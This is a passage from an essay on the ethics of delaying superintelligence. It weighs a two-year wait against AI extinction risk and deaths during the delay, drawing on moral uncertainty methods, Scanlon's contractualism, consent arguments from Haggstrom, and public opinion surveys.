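Waiting now wins, even though the new option is the worst on both views. This is a strong objection to the method, because a government's choice between two policies should not change when someone mentions a third that everybody rejects.

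Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord proposed a better version in 2020. They would equalise the variance (spread) of each view's scores across all possible options, rather than only the ones available today. The weights then stay the same from one decision to the next. But there are infinitely many possible options, and someone has to decide how much each counts towards the variance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that there is a principled way to do this.

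The example shows why a person might wait even if she leans towards the existing-people view. A two-year delay that removes one percentage point of risk lowers living people's expected years by only about 0.3%, while going now lowers the expected value of the long future by about 1.1%. If the scale includes outcomes as bad as the reckless group's, she should wait unless she is more than about 80% confident in the existing-people view.

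### A moral parliament

In 2009 Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the idea in 2021. The delegates vote on many decisions and can give way on one in return for support on another. In Bostrom's version, the delegates act as if an option with 40% of the votes had a 40% chance of winning, though the option with the most votes always wins. A majority therefore has a reason to bargain with the minority.

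Here the existing-people view would have 60 delegates and the total view 40. In a simple vote, the parliament would choose to go ahead now. But the total view's delegates care a great deal about one percentage point of extinction risk, and could offer a lot in return for waiting, such as support for a large health programme for people now alive. To make up for the whole loss from waiting, the programme would have to prevent about 34 million deaths, more than a quarter of those expected in the two years. That would be very hard to do in time, although deaths prevented later would also count.

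A less demanding compromise would be Bostrom's policy of building the system quickly and then pausing before launch, which would give both sides part of what they want.

The parliament's main weakness is that nobody has settled its rules. The outcome depends on which decisions are on the agenda and what happens if the delegates fail to agree. Someone who runs the debate in her own head can also easily reach the compromise she wanted from the start.

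### Complaints that individuals could make

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to add up benefits to different people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. He tests a principle by comparing individuals' objections one at a time. In his example, a technician in a television station is suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. His objection to being left there is stronger than any single viewer's objection to missing part of the match, so we should rescue him however many people are watching.

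This approach favours speed in the two-year case. A healthy 10-year-old in a rich country has perhaps a 0.02% chance of dying in the next two years, so going now would make her about one percentage point less likely to survive, and that is her objection to it. An 85-year-old woman has roughly a 15% chance of dying in that time. If the transition would give each of them centuries of healthy life, the woman has a much stronger objection to waiting than the child has to going now. Even if waiting two years removed the entire 10% risk, she would still be better off going now.

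A defender of waiting could reply that the old woman has already had a long life and the child has not. The defender could also compare people's outcomes instead of their chances, though Johann Frick argued in 2015 that policies that impose risk should be judged by people's chances. If we compare outcomes, a person whom the transition kills has about as strong a complaint as a person of the same age who dies while waiting, and it's unclear whether we may then decide by counting the people on each side.

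Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in 2017 that on Scanlon's approach, extinction is wrong only because of what it does to people who exist, such as killing them early or filling their last years with despair. On this view, the loss of later generations does not add to the wrong, because people who never exist have no complaint.

People who will exist have a stronger basis for complaint than people who never will. Rahul Kumar argued in 2003 that we can wrong later people even if they would not have existed had we acted differently, because we owe certain things to whoever turns out to be in their position. If a rushed transition led to a lasting dictatorship, the people living under it could object to the rush on these grounds. A two-year delay that made dictatorship less likely could therefore answer a real complaint, whereas one that only made extinction less likely would help only people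 already alive.

Frick argued in a 2017 paper that humanity's survival is valuable for its own sake, and not because later people would add happiness to the total. That gives society a further reason to wait, one that doesn't depend on any individual's complaint. But it doesn't determine how many of the 124 million deaths would be too many.

### The duty not to impose a deadly risk

If going now counts as killing and waiting counts only as letting people die, then in the two-year case a person who gives killing just a third more weight than failing to save should wait, even though the delay reduces the risk by only one percentage point. Most people who accept the distinction would give killing much more weight than that.

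However, waiting may harm people rather than merely fail to save them. One reader of Bostrom's paper compared a law that delays medical progress to holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. Another replied that a scientist who retires a year before she would have found a cure does not harm the patients who die without it. Both comparisons seem right, but they fit different policies. A company that slows its own work resembles the scientist who retires, while a government that forbids everyone's work must justify using force. It may well be able to, since the police could justifiably stop a surgeon whose operation had a 10% chance of killing everyone in the city.

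*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Haggstrom, 2025) begins with a taxi driver who, annoyed at having to wait for an opening bridge, asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but the driver at least asked them. Haggstrom complains that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives he may be risking.

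A duty never to impose any risk of death would forbid driving, so some level of risk must be acceptable. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put his own limit for AI at a 2% chance of extinction, partly because he hopes AI would protect us from other dangers. His limit rules out both going ahead now, at a 10% risk, and going ahead in two years, at 9%. If safety work removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, he would have to wait about 15 years.

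Such a limit also has to cover the whole transition. Haggstrom warns against applying it to each new AI model separately, because the risks accumulate. If every release had an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

### Who may decide

In medicine, informed consent gives each patient a veto over her own treatment. Haggstrom does not want to give everyone on Earth a veto over AI, since that would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. But he cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks that anything less should not be called informed consent, because it leaves individuals unable to opt out. Haggstrom asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent". He thinks this would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

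In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Haggstrom considers it reasonable to ask for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence.

Waiting also imposes deaths without consent, since nobody has asked the 124 million people who would die in the next two years whether they accept the delay. Society must either build or wait, so if each option required a majority and neither had one, one of them would have to be the default. Haggstrom makes not building the default. Someone can defend that choice by arguing that killing is worse than letting die, but then their case no longer rests on consent alone.

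Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply that a delay loses no lives if superintelligence would kill the same people anyway. They add that sick people probably have a better chance without it, because work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines can continue and specialised AI can help. Their reply is strong if catastrophe is nearly certain. At a 95% risk, lowering the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points is enough to justify a two-year delay on the existing-people view. But at a 10% risk, nine out of ten of the people who die waiting would have survived the transition.

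A majority vote would not treat everyone's interests equally either. People over 60, who tend to have the most to lose from a delay, are only about 15% of the world's population. Children under 15, who have the least to lose from waiting, make up about a quarter and would presumably have no vote. Later generations would have none. A vote could still be more legitimate than a company's decision, even if voters did not choose the date with the best expected results.

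### What people want

Haggstrom believes that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. Two 2025 polls of American adults support him. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 people. About 64% thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until they have shown it to be safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible without regulation. In a Gallup survey of more than 3,000 people, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development, and 9% preferred faster development.

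These answers show that people want caution, but neither poll asked them to weigh it against deaths during a delay. Someone who supports a slower pace might change her mind on hearing that her father could miss a cure, or support it more strongly on hearing that experts think AI could kill everyone.

In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published experiments on extinction with 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked extinction as the worst, but thought the larger difference was between no catastrophe and losing 80%. Fewer than a quarter of the British participants who were given no further information thought the difference between losing 80% and losing everyone was larger. About three-quarters did when told that humanity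 would otherwise have an extremely good future.

The change suggests that people had been thinking mainly about the immediate deaths, as someone who counts only existing people would. But many gave the long future great weight once they had a reason to think about it. Neither set of answers is obviously the one a government should follow.

In 2023 Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues reported six studies with 2,541 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be around 30% before preventing it became the highest priority. Arguments did little to change how people ranked extinction prevention against other problems. These views fit neither the undiscounted total view, which would give top priority to preventing far smaller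 risks, nor indifference to humanity's survival.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested in 2025 whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks, but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants worried more about these present harms than about catastrophe. Many of them might value a two-year delay more for the time it gives to deal with such problems than for the percentage point it takes off the risk of extinction.

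Support for very long lives is weaker than the calculations for existing people assume. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey of 2,012 American adults, 38% said they would want treatments that let them live to 120 or beyond and 56% said they would not, though about two-thirds thought most other people would. Good health makes a large difference. In a 2016 study of 1,000 Americans by Yael Donner and colleagues, about three-quarters wanted to live to at least 120 if they were sure of staying healthy, compared with a little over half if they were not.

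Bostrom cautions that people's stated preferences about the timing of AI may not match their interests, because they may disagree about how dangerous AI is or give the answer they think others approve of. Even so, a person who would truly refuse a longer life has little to gain from an earlier transition. If many of the 124 million would refuse it, the delay could be worthwhile for the living even if it removed less than 1.4 points of risk.
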